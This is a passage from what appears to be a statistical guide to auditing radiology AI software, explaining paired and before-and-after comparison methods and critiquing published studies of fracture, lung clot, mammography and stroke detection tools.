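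A department that has run its software in shadow mode already has most of the data for the standalone and added-flags comparisons. Testing assisted reading takes far more work, because radiologists have to read every scan twice.

Testing the software alone is cheaper, but it doesn't show whether the software helps radiologists. Software that makes more errors than radiologists may still help them if its errors are different, and more accurate software won't help if they dismiss its correct flags. Ferreira Branco, Botti and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Versus Musculoskeletal Radiologists*, tested fracture software called BoneView on 701 foot and ankle examinations in Geneva. BoneView is labeled as an aid for use during reading, but the study ran it alone. It found 74.3% of the fractures, while radiologists had identified 84.0% in their original reports.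 These figures are a good reason not to replace the radiologists with BoneView, but they don't show whether the radiologists would have found more fractures with its help.

### McNemar's test

Suppose radiologists read 100 scans that show a disease. They find it on 80 scans without AI and on 86 with it. Whether luck could explain the six extra scans depends on how many scans they found it on only with AI, and how many only without. The totals would be the same if those counts were six and zero or 20 and 14.

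A case that one method gets right and the other gets wrong is a discordant pair, and McNemar's test uses only these pairs. Let b be the number of scans gained with AI, c the number lost, and a the number found both ways:

- Found without AI: a + c = 80
- Found with AI: a + b = 86
- Difference: b − c = 6

Scans found both with and without AI cancel out, and scans missed both times don't enter the sum, so all the evidence of a difference is in b and c. If AI made no difference overall, each discordant scan would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, like a coin toss. The exact version of the test calculates how often b + c fair tosses would split at least as unevenly as the observed counts.

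Nine gains and three losses correspond to 12 coin tosses, which have 4,096 possible sequences. Three or fewer losses occur in 1 + 12 + 66 + 220 = 299 of them, or 7.3%. Doubling this to include splits at least this uneven in the other direction gives a p-value of 0.15.

| Gained with AI | Lost with AI | Found both ways | Missed both ways | McNemar's exact p-value | p-value ignoring the pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
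| 6 | 0 | 80 | 14 | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| 9 | 3 | 77 | 11 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 14 | 66 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.26 |

The last column comes from a test for two separate groups of 100 patients. The test gives the same result in every row because it uses only the totals of 80 and 86. A team should therefore record both results for every scan, since nobody can recover the discordant pairs from two percentages.

The number of discordant pairs also limits what the exact test can detect. Five gains and no losses give a p-value of 0.06, so a significant result requires at least six discordant pairs. To plan an audit, a team can use the earlier sample-size formula for testing against a standard and set the standard to 50%. If the team expects three gains for every loss, it needs about 29 discordant pairs for 80% power. At 12 discordant pairs per 100 diseased scans, the audit needs about 240 diseased scans.

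Statisticians use several versions of the test. The approximate version divides b − c by the square root of b + c and compares the result with a normal distribution. The mid-p version subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake compared the versions in 9,595 scenarios with no real difference, using the usual threshold of 0.05 (*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, 2013). The exact test gave false positives 2.0% of the time on average, so it also misses real differences more often than necessary. The mid-p version averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. The approximate version averaged 4.3% and exceeded 5% in 29% of scenarios, though never by more than 0.4 percentage points.

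Fagerland and colleagues advise never reporting the exact test. *TRIAGE*, a guide to evaluating medical AI, notes that analysts often prefer the mid-p version for small and moderate samples. For the nine gains and three losses, the mid-p version gives a p-value of 0.09, compared with 0.15 from the exact test. As with confidence intervals, the team should choose a version before it sees the results.

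### Specificity and predictive values

The test on diseased scans does not measure false alarms. A team needs a second McNemar's test on the scans without disease, where the discordant pairs are false alarms that occurred with only one of the two methods. A single test on all the scans can mislead, because gains in one group can hide losses in the other. If the only changes with AI were ten more cancers detected and ten more false alarms, 10 scans would be read correctly only with AI and 10 only without it, giving a p-value of 1.

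Combining examinations with and without an injury can also create a significant result. In the study by Ferreira Branco and colleagues, radiologists found 24 of 29 injuries to the Chopart joint in the middle of the foot and the software found 18, a difference with an exact p-value of 0.07. For overall accuracy, which also counts the 672 examinations without this injury, the p-value was 0.039. The paper does not give the discordant counts, meaning the cases that only the radiologists or only the software got right, but only one set fits its figures. Among the 29 injuries, the radiologists alone were right seven times and the software alone was right once. Among the other 672 examinations, the only net difference was one extra false alarm by the software, which changed the counts from 7 and 1 to 8 and 1 and made the result significant.

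Comparing predictive values requires a different method from comparing sensitivities. Sensitivity has the same denominator in both readings, the diseased scans, but the denominator of positive predictive value is the scans called positive, which will partly differ between readings. Analysts can compare the two predictive values by their ratio, the relative predictive value, which is 1 when there is no difference. They can then calculate a confidence interval that accounts for the overlap between the two sets of scans.

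### The Dutch lung clot study

Langius-Wiffen, de Jong and colleagues (2023), in *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy*, ran Aidoc software on CT scans of 3,316 consecutive patients with suspected lung clots at a Dutch academic hospital. They compared the software's standalone output with the original reports, which radiologists and residents had written without AI.

| Patients | Errors in the report only | Errors by the software only | Published p-value | Exact p-value (recalculated) |
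|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a clot | 60 missed | 23 missed | Below 0.001 | Below 0.001 |
| Without a clot | 9 false alarms | 2 false alarms | 0.035 | 0.065 |

The software's sensitivity was 96.8%, compared with 91.6% for the reports. Its specificity was 99.9%, compared with 99.7%, a difference of only seven false alarms among about 2,600 patients. The published p-value for specificity matches the approximate version of McNemar's test, and the mid-p version gives 0.039. Only the exact test gives a p-value above 0.05. The positive predictive value was 99.7% for the software and 98.6% for the reports, a ratio of about 1.01, and the study reports this difference as significant too (p = 0.030).

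The way the study established the truth matters more than the choice of test. When the report and the software agreed, the researchers took the shared answer as correct. They reviewed only the 95 disagreements. A chest radiologist and another doctor judged each one independently, with the report and the software's output in view, and a cardiothoracic radiologist decided the cases on which they differed. (The errors in the table add up to 94, so one patient is unaccounted for.)

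Reviewing only the disagreements inflates both sensitivities, because clots that both methods missed are never counted. It does not affect McNemar's test, which uses only the clots that one method found and the other missed. The test result does depend on how the reviewers settled the disagreements. Of the 60 clots that the reports missed, 46 were subsegmental (in small outer branches of the arteries). Readers often disagree about whether such a clot is present, and these reviewers could see that the software had marked it.

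If the reviewers had decided that seven of the 60 were not clots, the software would have had nine false alarms, the same number as the reports. They would have had to reject about 21 before the difference in missed clots stopped being significant on the exact test. The study therefore gives fairly strong evidence that the software missed fewer clots, but weak evidence that it raised fewer false alarms.

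Langius-Wiffen and colleagues conclude that AI-assisted reporting can prevent missed findings. That is plausible, but the radiologists in the study wrote their reports without seeing the software's marks, so nobody knows how many of the 60 they would have accepted.

### The college's pneumothorax protocol

The Royal College of Radiologists sets out an audit of pneumothorax software. The software first runs in shadow mode, with its output hidden from clinicians, and the team repeats the audit once clinicians can see the output. In the simple version, the team reviews every chest X-ray the software flagged and calculates the positive predictive value. It also checks whether emergency department staff had noted the pneumothorax before the radiology report arrived.

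The in-depth version covers unflagged X-rays as well. A keyword search or language-processing program finds the reports that mention a pneumothorax, leaving out phrases such as "no pneumothorax". The team matches these reports to the software's output, and an expert radiologist ideally settles the disagreements. From the shadow-mode results, the team calculates what the college calls the enhanced detection rate:

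enhanced detection rate = pneumothoraces that the report missed and the software flagged ÷ all confirmed pneumothoraces

Suppose radiologists reported 80 of 100 confirmed pneumothoraces, and the software flagged 12 of the 20 they missed. The enhanced detection rate is 12%, and a team might conclude that radiologists using the software would find 92.

The radiologists would find 92 only if they accepted all 12 correct flags and never dropped a correct finding because the software had not flagged it. If they accepted nine of the flags and dropped three pneumothoraces that they would have reported unaided, they would find 86. The earlier table shows these nine gains and three losses, which give a p-value of 0.15. The enhanced detection rate does not count losses. For the same reason, a team should not use McNemar's test on an added-flags comparison. With losses fixed at zero, six correct flags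 would always give a p-value of 0.03, even if radiologists would have ignored every one.

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the gap can be. Two people read each mammogram in the NHS breast screening programme. If they disagree, or at some centres if either wants to recall the woman for tests, the case goes to arbitration. The study replaced the second reader's past decisions with the output of Google's software for 45,602 women. Then 22 readers, working in pairs, arbitrated the cases that needed it, both with the software as second reader and with the original human reader. The study counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, including many that were hard or impossible to see at the time of screening, so all the percentages are low.

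| Share of cancers | Two human readers | One human reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by at least one reader | 55.7% | 65.4% |
| Recalled after arbitration | 48.0% | 49.2% |

After arbitration, the gain in detection with AI was 1.2 percentage points (confidence interval −0.7 to 3.2), whereas adding up the flags suggests a gain of almost ten points. The drop after arbitration was greatest for cancers that routine screening had not detected at the time. The human and AI pairing flagged 32.4% of interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds, before arbitration and 8.8% after it. For cancers found at the next round, the share fell from 34.0% to 8.1%.

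The arbitrators overruled 93 correct recalls by the software, often with good reason. In 36 of the 84 cases with a recorded cancer location, the software had marked only the wrong places. These recalls count as correct when results are counted per woman, but a reader looking at the marked places would have no reason to recall the woman.

The enhanced detection rate also ignores false alarms. In the example, it would be 12% whether the software raised ten false flags or a thousand. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports both extra cancers and false alarms from a live service in Aberdeen. Routine double reading of 10,889 women's mammograms found 106 cancers. The software flagged 1,345 women whom the routine process had not recalled. Staff looked at their mammograms again, recalled 55 of the women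 and found 11 more cancers.

By the college's formula, the enhanced detection rate would be 11 ÷ 117, or 9.4%. For each of those 11 cancers, staff reviewed about 122 flagged mammograms and recalled four women who turned out not to have cancer. Most of the reviews took 30 seconds or less, so they added only modestly to staff workload. The count of 11 may omit some cancers that the software flagged, because follow-up may reveal cancer in some of the women whom staff decided not to recall. An audit team that reports an enhanced detection rate should give the number of false flags beside it.

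The protocol's definition of a false positive also needs correcting. An expert is meant to review disagreements, but the protocol defines a false positive as a flag "not confirmed in report". The 12 pneumothoraces that only the software found would therefore count as false positives in the positive predictive value but as true positives in the enhanced detection rate. Suppose the software also flagged 70 of the 80 reported cases and raised 30 false alarms. Its positive predictive value would be 70 ÷ 112 = 63% based on the reports, and 82 ÷ 112 = 73% based on the expert's review. The team should use the expert's finding throughout.

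### Non-inferiority in NHS breast screening

If a hospital wants AI mainly to save staff time, it needs to show only that accuracy does not fall too far. A non-significant McNemar's test cannot show this, because a small audit may miss even a large fall. Non-inferiority testing instead assumes that the fall is too large unless the data show otherwise. The team first agrees on a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss of performance it will accept. It then calculates a confidence interval for the difference in performance between readings with and without AI, and the software passes only if the whole interval lies on the acceptable side of the margin.

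For paired results on n scans, an approximate 95% interval is:

(b − c) ÷ n ± 1.96 × √[b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n] ÷ n

With the earlier example and a margin of five percentage points, the results are as follows.

| Gained | Lost | Change in sensitivity | 95% interval, in percentage points | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | +6 | 1.3 to 10.7 | Non-inferior, and also better |
| 9 | 3 | +6 | −0.7 to 12.7 | Non-inferior |
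| 20 | 14 | +6 | −5.4 to 17.4 | Not shown to be non-inferior |

In the last row, radiologists found six more diseased scans with AI than without it, but the result still fails the test. So many readings changed in both directions that a true loss of more than five points remains possible.

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, several of whom work for Google, applied this test to the same Google software in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026). They ran it on past mammograms of 115,973 women from five NHS screening services and compared its decisions with those of the first human reader, so this is a standalone comparison. They set a margin of five percentage points in advance for both sensitivity and specificity.

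The reference standard was any breast cancer diagnosed within 39 months, which covers the three-year gap between screening rounds and some delay. Of the 2,001 cancers, routine screening detected 876 at the original screen, 336 were interval cancers and 789 were found at the next round. The long follow-up makes the comparison fairer to the software. If only cancers found at the original screen had counted, a cancer that the software flagged and the readers missed would have counted as a false alarm.

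| | Software | First reader | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 54.1% | 43.7% | +10.4 points | Superior |
| Specificity | 94.3% | 95.2% | −0.9 points | Non-inferior |

The sensitivity result is impressive, but some of the flags may have been right by accident. The software flagged a quarter of the interval cancers, but it marked the actual lesion in only 58% of those.

The specificity result warrants more caution. A fall of 0.9 points means about 1,000 more false alarms among the 113,972 women without cancer. The first reader falsely recalled 4.8% of these women, but under the study's margin, software that falsely recalled nearly 9.8% could still have counted as non-inferior in a study this large. Kelly and colleagues describe the margin as strict by the standards of earlier breast screening research, though they acknowledge that small falls in specificity can lead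 to many unnecessary investigations. Warren and colleagues, who used the same margin, suggest setting a separate one for specificity. Screening studies include enough healthy women to make a much smaller margin practical.

### Scans read by the same person

McNemar's test assumes that the result on one scan tells you nothing about the result on another. In breast screening, one person may read thousands of mammograms, and a reader who tends to overlook faint calcifications will do so repeatedly. Such scans form a cluster, and a cluster carries less information than the same number of unrelated scans. A common approximation divides the sample size by:

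1 + (m − 1) × r

The effective sample size is the total number of scans divided by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of scans in each cluster and r is the correlation between results in the same cluster. If each reader's scans form a cluster of 100 and the correlation is only 0.02, the divisor is 2.98, so 3,000 scans give about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. Ignoring this correlation makes confidence intervals too narrow and p-values too small.

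Kelly and colleagues grouped the mammograms by reader and used a version of McNemar's test for clustered data. They limited the size of each group so that nobody could identify the busiest readers, which may have left out some of the correlation between readings by the same person. This is unlikely to matter when the differences are as clear as theirs, but it could change the conclusion in a department where four radiologists wrote all the reports.

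### What happened on live scans

Kelly and colleagues then ran the software at two of the screening services for about two months from late 2023. The results did not influence anyone's care. The study included 9,266 women, 73 of whom had cancer found at screening.

| | Software's recall rate | First reader's recall rate |
|---|---|---|
| Service 1, original threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Service 2, original threshold | 12.3% | 5.3% |
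| Service 1, new threshold | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2, new threshold | 10% | 4.7% |

At the original threshold, the software recalled at least seven more women per hundred than the first reader did. Fewer than one woman in a hundred had cancer, so nearly all the extra recalls were false alarms. The loss of specificity exceeded the five-point margin the software had met on past scans. The researchers had set the threshold using mammograms from about eight years earlier, and the services had since introduced newer machines.

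After about two weeks, the researchers chose a new threshold, aiming to keep the software's recall rate within two percentage points of the first reader's. Service 1 barely met this goal, while service 2 was still more than five points above. A non-inferiority result on archived scans is therefore a reason to start a silent trial on current scans and review the recall rate from the first week.

### Reading the same scans twice

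Measuring assisted reading directly requires a multi-reader study, in which several radiologists read the same scans with and without AI. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues (2025) asked seven radiologists to mark fractures on 336 X-ray images of 48 children with brittle bone disease. The radiologists read the images first without AI, then with it at least eight weeks later.

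| | Radiologists alone | Radiologists with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, by examination | 83.4% | 90.7% | 74.8% |
| Sensitivity, by examination | 87.9% | 91.9% | 86.2% |
| Specificity, by examination | 76.5% | 88.8% | 57.1% |
| Sensitivity, by fracture | 79.9% | 77.1% | 61.2% |

The software was less accurate than the radiologists, yet their accuracy improved when they used it, mainly because they withdrew false alarms. They also withdrew some correct findings. On average, each radiologist marked 19 of the 206 fractures only in the second round, with the software, and 25 only in the first. The software had also failed to mark about 16 of those 25. An added-flags comparison could only have predicted an increase in sensitivity by fracture.

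The gap between the two readings, called the washout period, gives radiologists time to forget the scans. *Systematic review of the performance evaluation of clinicians* found washouts ranging from a few hours to two months and cites advice to allow at least two weeks. Radiologists may remember difficult scans for much longer. But during a very long gap, a radiologist's own criteria for calling a scan abnormal may change.

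A washout period does not control for the order of the readings. All seven radiologists in the fracture study used AI in the second round, so any improvement from practice would look like a benefit of the software. Pauling and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future studies include radiologists who read without AI both times, or who use it in the first round.

A crossed design balances the order of the readings so that practice helps those with and without AI about equally. In *AI-Based Myocardial Segmentation and Attenuation Mapping Improved Detection of Myocardial Ischemia*, six readers assessed 119 heart scans with and without coloured maps produced by AI. In the first session, three readers had the maps for the first 60 scans and the other three had them for the remaining 59. They swapped at least two weeks later. Because each reader assessed every scan twice, the study required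 1,428 readings.

A study can be called "fully crossed" without having this balance. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* defines the term to mean that every reader reads every case by both methods, in any order. *Enhancing Radiologist Efficiency with AI* describes its study of aortic tears as fully crossed, but all three radiologists read the scans without AI first and with it a month later.

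The analysis has to treat both the scans and the readers as samples. A team usually wants to know how AI would affect its radiologists in general on future patients, and different scans or readers would have given a different answer. When seven radiologists each read 107 examinations, the resulting 749 readings are not independent. Pauling and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals as if one average radiologist had read 107 unrelated examinations, although some children had more than one. The intervals therefore leave out the differences between radiologists and are probably too narrow.

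In an invented example, one radiologist's sensitivity rises by 12 percentage points with AI, another's rises by 1 and a third's falls by 4. The average gain is 3 points, but the 95% confidence interval, based only on the variation between these three people, runs from about −17 to +23. If six radiologists showed the same spread, it would run from about −5 to +11. Reading more scans would measure each person's change more precisely, but it would not make the three radiologists any more typical of their colleagues.

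Even published studies often use few readers. *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*, a review of such studies, found a median of six readers, and 69% of the studies had fewer than ten. A department with only three or four willing radiologists can still run the comparison, but it should report the result as applying only to those radiologists and show each person's gains and losses separately.

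## Comparing periods before and after AI was introduced

Few departments can have their radiologists read every scan twice, so many compare results from before and after they introduced the software. The data usually exist already and come from radiologists' ordinary work. A re-audit makes the same kind of comparison. The ankle X-ray team, for instance, compared 100 X-rays taken before its teaching session with 100 taken afterwards.

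The two periods contain different patients, and other things may also have changed between them. Any of these differences can be mistaken for an effect of the software or hide a real one.

### Chi-square and Fisher's exact test

Each patient appears in only one period, so the readings can't be paired as McNemar's test requires. The usual choice is the chi-square test, which compares the observed counts with the counts expected if the rate had stayed the same.

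Gurabi, Hosseini-Begtary and colleagues (2026), in *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography*, give suitable figures from a Budapest hospital. Radiologists there missed 68 of 621 fractures before they had AI and 57 of 567 afterwards. The calculation runs as follows:

1. Over both periods, they missed 125 of 1,188 fractures, or 10.5%.
2. At that rate, they would have missed 65.3 in the first period and 59.7 in the second.
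3. Each observed count differs from its expected count by about 2.7.
4. Squaring that difference, dividing it by each expected count (missed and found, in both periods) and adding the four results gives a chi-square of 0.25.

For a table of this size, a chi-square above 3.84 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05. A value of 0.25 gives p = 0.615, so chance could easily explain the difference.

The chi-square test is an approximation that becomes unreliable when an expected count falls below about five. Fisher's exact test suits small counts because it calculates the probability of each possible split. Albano, Vignati and colleagues (2026), in *Fracture Detection on Bone Radiographs*, used it at a Milan hospital that recalled 51 patients with fractures, 26 before AI and 25 after. The three patients who needed extra X-rays were all in the later group. If those three were drawn at random from the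 51, the chance that all would come from the later group would be 25/51 × 24/50 × 23/49, or 11%, which matches the published p-value.

Neither test can identify the cause of a difference. A small p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation, but the cause could still be the software, the patients, the staff or the weather.

### What else changes between two periods

Suppose radiologists find 95% of obvious fractures and 70% of subtle ones, and AI raises the rate for subtle fractures to 78%. Suppose also that subtle fractures are more common in the period after AI was introduced.

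| | Obvious fractures | Subtle fractures | Overall sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 80% of cases, 95% found | 20% of cases, 70% found | 90.0% |
| After AI | 70% of cases, 95% found | 30% of cases, 78% found | 89.9% |

The software helped, but the audit would show no change. If the mix of fractures had shifted the other way, to 90% obvious ones, sensitivity would have risen to 92.5% without any AI.

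Real departments change at least this much. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers 117,063 CT scans for suspected lung clots at eight US sites that introduced detection software between 2019 and 2022. The share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% before the software to 75% after it, and the radiologists' average time since medical school rose from 13.3 to 15.8 years. Each radiologist also read about twice as many of these scans per month. The paper's abstract presents this increase as a sign of better workflow, but the body lists changes in the workforce and in scan volumes as other possible reasons.

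Seasons matter particularly for fractures, because icy pavements and summer sports cause different injuries in different people. New trainees often start in the same month each year, so a department's level of experience also varies with the time of year.

The timing of the purchase can also make the comparison misleading. *Evaluating the impact of healthcare interventions using routine data* warns of regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually bad result to be followed by a more ordinary one. A hospital that buys fracture software after missing unusually many fractures will probably miss fewer in the next few months even if the software doesn't help.

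### The Budapest fracture study

The Budapest radiologists had no AI from 1 to 16 November 2023. From 1 to 13 February 2024, they could look at the output of BoneView, the fracture software in the Geneva study, whenever they chose. Gurabi and colleagues also evaluated the software on its own in both periods, running it on the November images after the radiologists had reported them. A musculoskeletal radiologist decided which images really showed fractures. The counts here are calculated from the published percentages.

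| Fractures found | November, no AI | February, AI optional | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By radiologists | 553 of 621 (89.1%) | 510 of 567 (89.9%) | +0.9 points | 0.615 |
| By the software alone | 545 of 621 (87.8%) | 530 of 567 (93.5%) | +5.7 points | 0.0008 |

The first row suggests that making AI available changed little, although the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 4.4. The second row casts doubt on the whole comparison because the software's own score rose. The paper names only one version of the software, 2.6.0, and mentions no change of threshold. A fixed version should give the same answer on an image whether or not a radiologist can see it. If the version stayed the same, the rise must come from the images or from the expert's decisions about them, and either could also have affected the radiologists' score.

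Gurabi and colleagues interpret the rise in the software's score as a sign of "improved robustness of the algorithm" and say that the software became more effective in routine use. The study's design cannot support this conclusion. The software's score works better as a control, because it should stay the same if only the radiologists' access to AI has changed. It changed by more than six times as much as the radiologists' score did.

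The fractures in February may simply have been easier to detect. The paper does not break its results down by body part or type of fracture, so readers cannot check. The reference standard may also have shifted. The published counts imply that in November the radiologists and the software missed five of the same fractures and shared three false alarms, but that in February they shared no errors. This is surprising, because both tend to miss the same faint fractures. The expert may have relied more on the radiologists' and software's answers in February, when the software's output was already in the image archive. The paper does not report whether the expert could see that output.

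The tests treat the 621 November fractures as independent, but they came from only 429 patients. Fractures in one patient form a cluster, and the software sometimes drew a single box around neighbouring ones, so the published p-values are too small. The paper's second analysis avoids this problem by counting each patient once. There, the software's sensitivity rose from 90.4% to 95.6% (p = 0.004), an improvement that is still hard to attribute to chance. The radiologists' sensitivity rose from 93.2% to 95.1% (p = 0.264).

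The study did not record when radiologists looked at the AI's results, so it measures the effect of offering the software, which may be much smaller than the effect of using it. For example, if using the software had raised sensitivity by four percentage points but radiologists had opened it for only a quarter of patients, the overall gain would have been one point. The counts suggest that the software's correct marks had little influence. Radiologists missed 63 fractures that the software found in November and 57 in February, which was 10.1% of all fractures in each month. We don't know whether radiologists never saw the February marks or saw and rejected them, and these two problems call for different remedies.

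Gurabi and colleagues also claim non-inferiority, but they set no margin and rely on a non-significant test. In November, the software found 63 fractures that the radiologists missed and missed 71 that they found (p = 0.546). The same counts give a confidence interval for the software's sensitivity that runs from 4.9 percentage points below the radiologists' to 2.4 points above. The software would therefore narrowly pass with a five-point margin but fail with a three-point margin. Accounting for patients with several fractures could widen the interval enough that the software would fail with a five-point margin too.

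The paper justifies its sample size with a calculation that 391 fracture cases are enough to detect a two-point difference between the software and the radiologists. That is about right if the two disagree on only 2% of fractures, but they disagreed on 22% in November, and at that rate the test would need about 4,200 cases.

### The Milan night-shift study

At the Milan hospital, orthopaedic surgeons interpret X-rays at night without a radiologist in the building. A radiologist checks every image the next morning, and the hospital recalls patients if the radiologist and surgeon disagree in a way that matters. Albano and colleagues counted these recalls for five months before the surgeons had BoneView and five months after.

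| | Patients X-rayed | Recalls | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 to January 2025, no AI | 13,813 | 31 | 0.22% |
| February to June 2025, with AI | 14,842 | 27 | 0.18% |

The difference is not significant (p = 0.42). A rate ratio with a confidence interval is more informative. Dividing the second rate by the first gives 0.81, a fall of 19%. When events are rare, the uncertainty depends almost entirely on the number of events:

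95% interval = rate ratio × e^(±1.96 × √(1/31 + 1/27))

The interval runs from about 0.48 to 1.36, so the true recall rate could have halved or risen by a third. Only 58 of nearly 29,000 patients were recalled, which is too few to show whether the rate fell or rose.

To plan a study that could settle it, a team needs the expected rates before (p₁) and after (p₂). For 80% power and the usual threshold of 0.05, the number of patients in each period is:

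n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

With Milan's starting rate of 0.224%, the formula gives the following.

| Fall in recalls to be detected | Patients per period | Time per period at Milan's pace |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 21,000 | 7 months |
| 30% | About 66,000 | Nearly 2 years |
| 20% | About 157,000 | 4½ years |

If AI really had cut recalls by 20%, a study of Milan's size would have had about a 13% chance of a statistically significant result. Over nine years, the hospital would change its software, scanners and staff several times.

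Choosing a more common error reduces the number of patients needed but hardly changes the number of errors needed. Radiologists at the Budapest hospital missed 11% of fractures, and detecting a 20% fall in that rate would take about 2,900 fractures per period. In both hospitals, the first period would have to contain more than 300 errors. A department can count last year's errors to see whether the comparison is worth attempting.

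Albano and colleagues acknowledge that the study is underpowered and conclude that their results do not support introducing the software on night shifts. The conclusion is fair given the missing evidence, but it does not prove that the software makes no difference.

The comparison also had a problem that more patients would not have fixed. From February, the radiologist checking the images each morning could also see the AI's marks, so the AI affected both the surgeons' readings and the check used to count their errors. Suppose the surgeons miss 40 fractures in the first period and the radiologist catches 75% of them, which leads to 30 recalls. With AI, the surgeons miss only 32, but the radiologist now catches 90%, which leads to 29. Recalls would fall by only 3% even though missed fractures fell by 20%. The bias can also make the AI look better than it is. If the software fails to mark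 a fracture and the absence of a mark reassures both the surgeon and the radiologist, nobody recalls the patient and the error is not counted.

Albano and colleagues argue that this does not weaken the study, and cite a meta-analysis in which AI raised readers' sensitivity from 67% to 80%. But if AI makes the checking radiologist more sensitive, the check was stricter in the second period. One sign of this in their data is that three patients came back for extra X-rays after the change and none before, and the AI had marked the suspicious spot in each case. Without those recalls, the rate ratio would be 0.72 instead of 0.81. Blinding the checking radiologist would have avoided the problem.

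### The same months in different years

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence Software for Limb Radiographic Fracture Recognition* (2024) reports how often emergency doctors in Poitiers, France, disagreed with radiologists about whether a limb was fractured. To account for seasonal differences, the study compared January to June 2020, without BoneView, with the same months of 2021, when the software was in use. Disagreements fell from 118 among 1,780 patients (6.6%) to 98 among 1,940 (5.1%), with p = 0.04.

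Matching the months removed one difference between the periods but left others. France's first COVID-19 lockdown fell in the middle of the earlier period, and the later period had three times as many shoulder X-rays. In 2021 the emergency doctor and the radiologist could see the same AI marks, so they could agree more often without either becoming more accurate.

The paper also misstates its own result in two ways. First, it reports a fall of 17%, but that is the fall in the number of disagreements, from 118 to 98. The rate fell by 24%, because there were more patients in 2021. Second, it reports no change in the disagreements that mattered for treatment, because they made up 55% of all disagreements in the first period and 54% in the second (p = 0.99). That share would have stayed at 55% even if AI had halved every kind of disagreement, so the relevant denominator is patients. Disagreements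 that mattered fell from 3.7% to 2.7% of patients, about the same proportional fall as for all disagreements, though it was not significant (p ≈ 0.11).

The Milan study makes a similar error. It compares missed fractures as a share of recalls, 16 of 26 before AI and 13 of 25 after, but the risk to patients is 16 in 13,813 before and 13 in 14,842 after. It also reports that treatment changed for 0.0006% of patients before and 0.0005% after. The correct figures are roughly a hundred times higher, about 0.07% and 0.05%.

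### Interrupted time series

Two totals cannot show whether a rate was already falling before the software arrived. An interrupted time series uses many measurements instead, such as monthly error rates, and fits a line to them:

rate = a + b × (months since the start) + c × (1 once AI is in use, otherwise 0) + d × (months since AI began)

Here a is the starting level and b is the existing trend. The effect of AI appears as c, a jump in the level, and d, a change in the slope. The analysis assumes that the old trend would have continued without AI, and that nothing else that affects the outcome changed when the software was introduced.

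*Prospective economic evaluation of a predictive artificial intelligence model for sepsis* studied software that does not read images. The average cost per patient was already falling by €129 every quarter before the AI was introduced. Over two years that adds up to about €1,000, which a simple before-and-after comparison would have credited to the software. After allowing for this trend, the analysts estimated that costs dropped by €1,550 when the AI began (p = 0.05). The arrival of COVID-19 then raised costs by about €5,100. The analysts could model this increase separately because they knew when it started, but they could not have separated it from the AI's effect if both had begun at the same time.

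The method needs a long record, preferably two years before and two years after AI was introduced, to distinguish seasonal changes from trends. It also needs enough events in each month. Milan averaged about six recalls a month, so chance alone could make its monthly count vary from about two to eleven.

Staff also need time to get used to new software. The radiologists studied by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues rejected 30% of positive AI results in the first year, but only 12% by the second. They may have learned that the software was usually right, or begun checking it less carefully. An audit in the first months would have missed this change. To allow for such changes, a Swedish study, *Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system*, split the time after introduction into a learning period and an established one. The median time from CT scan to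 the start of clot removal was 47 minutes before the software, 36 in the learning period and 35 in the established one.

### Comparison sites and difference-in-differences

A hospital that did not introduce the software can show what would have happened anyway. The method called difference-in-differences subtracts its change from the change at the hospital with AI:

effect = (after − before, with AI) − (after − before, without AI)

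*Artificial intelligence imaging decision support for acute stroke treatment in England* (Nagaratnam, Neuhaus and colleagues, 2025) compares periods before and after the introduction of software that helps doctors identify patients for thrombectomy, the removal of a clot from a brain artery. Twenty-six hospitals introduced the software together, and the study compares them with England's other 81 stroke hospitals.

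| Share of stroke patients who had a thrombectomy | January 2019 to February 2020 | January 2022 to February 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 hospitals in the programme | 2.3% | 4.6% | +2.3 points |
| 81 other hospitals | 1.6% | 2.6% | +1.0 point |
| Difference-in-differences | | | +1.3 points |

Thrombectomies doubled in the programme's 26 hospitals, but the rate also rose by more than 60% elsewhere, as doctors began to treat more kinds of stroke. A simple before-and-after study of the 26 hospitals would have missed that wider rise. Once the analysis allows for it, the odds of a thrombectomy rose 1.24 times as much in the programme's hospitals as elsewhere (confidence interval 1.08 to 1.43).

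The main assumption is that both groups would have followed parallel paths without the software, but paths that are parallel in percentage points may not be parallel in proportional terms. Without the software, the 26 hospitals would have reached 3.3% if they had gained the same one point as the rest, or about 3.7% if they had grown by the same proportion. The software's apparent contribution is 1.3 points in the first case and 0.9 in the second. The best available check is to plot both groups for several years before the change, though their paths might have diverged afterwards even without the software.

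The comparison hospitals must also remain without AI. By the end of the study, 69% of the other hospitals had adopted stroke AI, which probably made the software's effect look smaller. On the other hand, the 26 hospitals in the programme were not chosen at random, and joining it may have brought extra training and attention. Four authors worked for the manufacturer, although, according to the paper, an independent body and clinical investigators did the analysis. The result is good evidence that the programme increased treatment, but weaker evidence that the software itself did.

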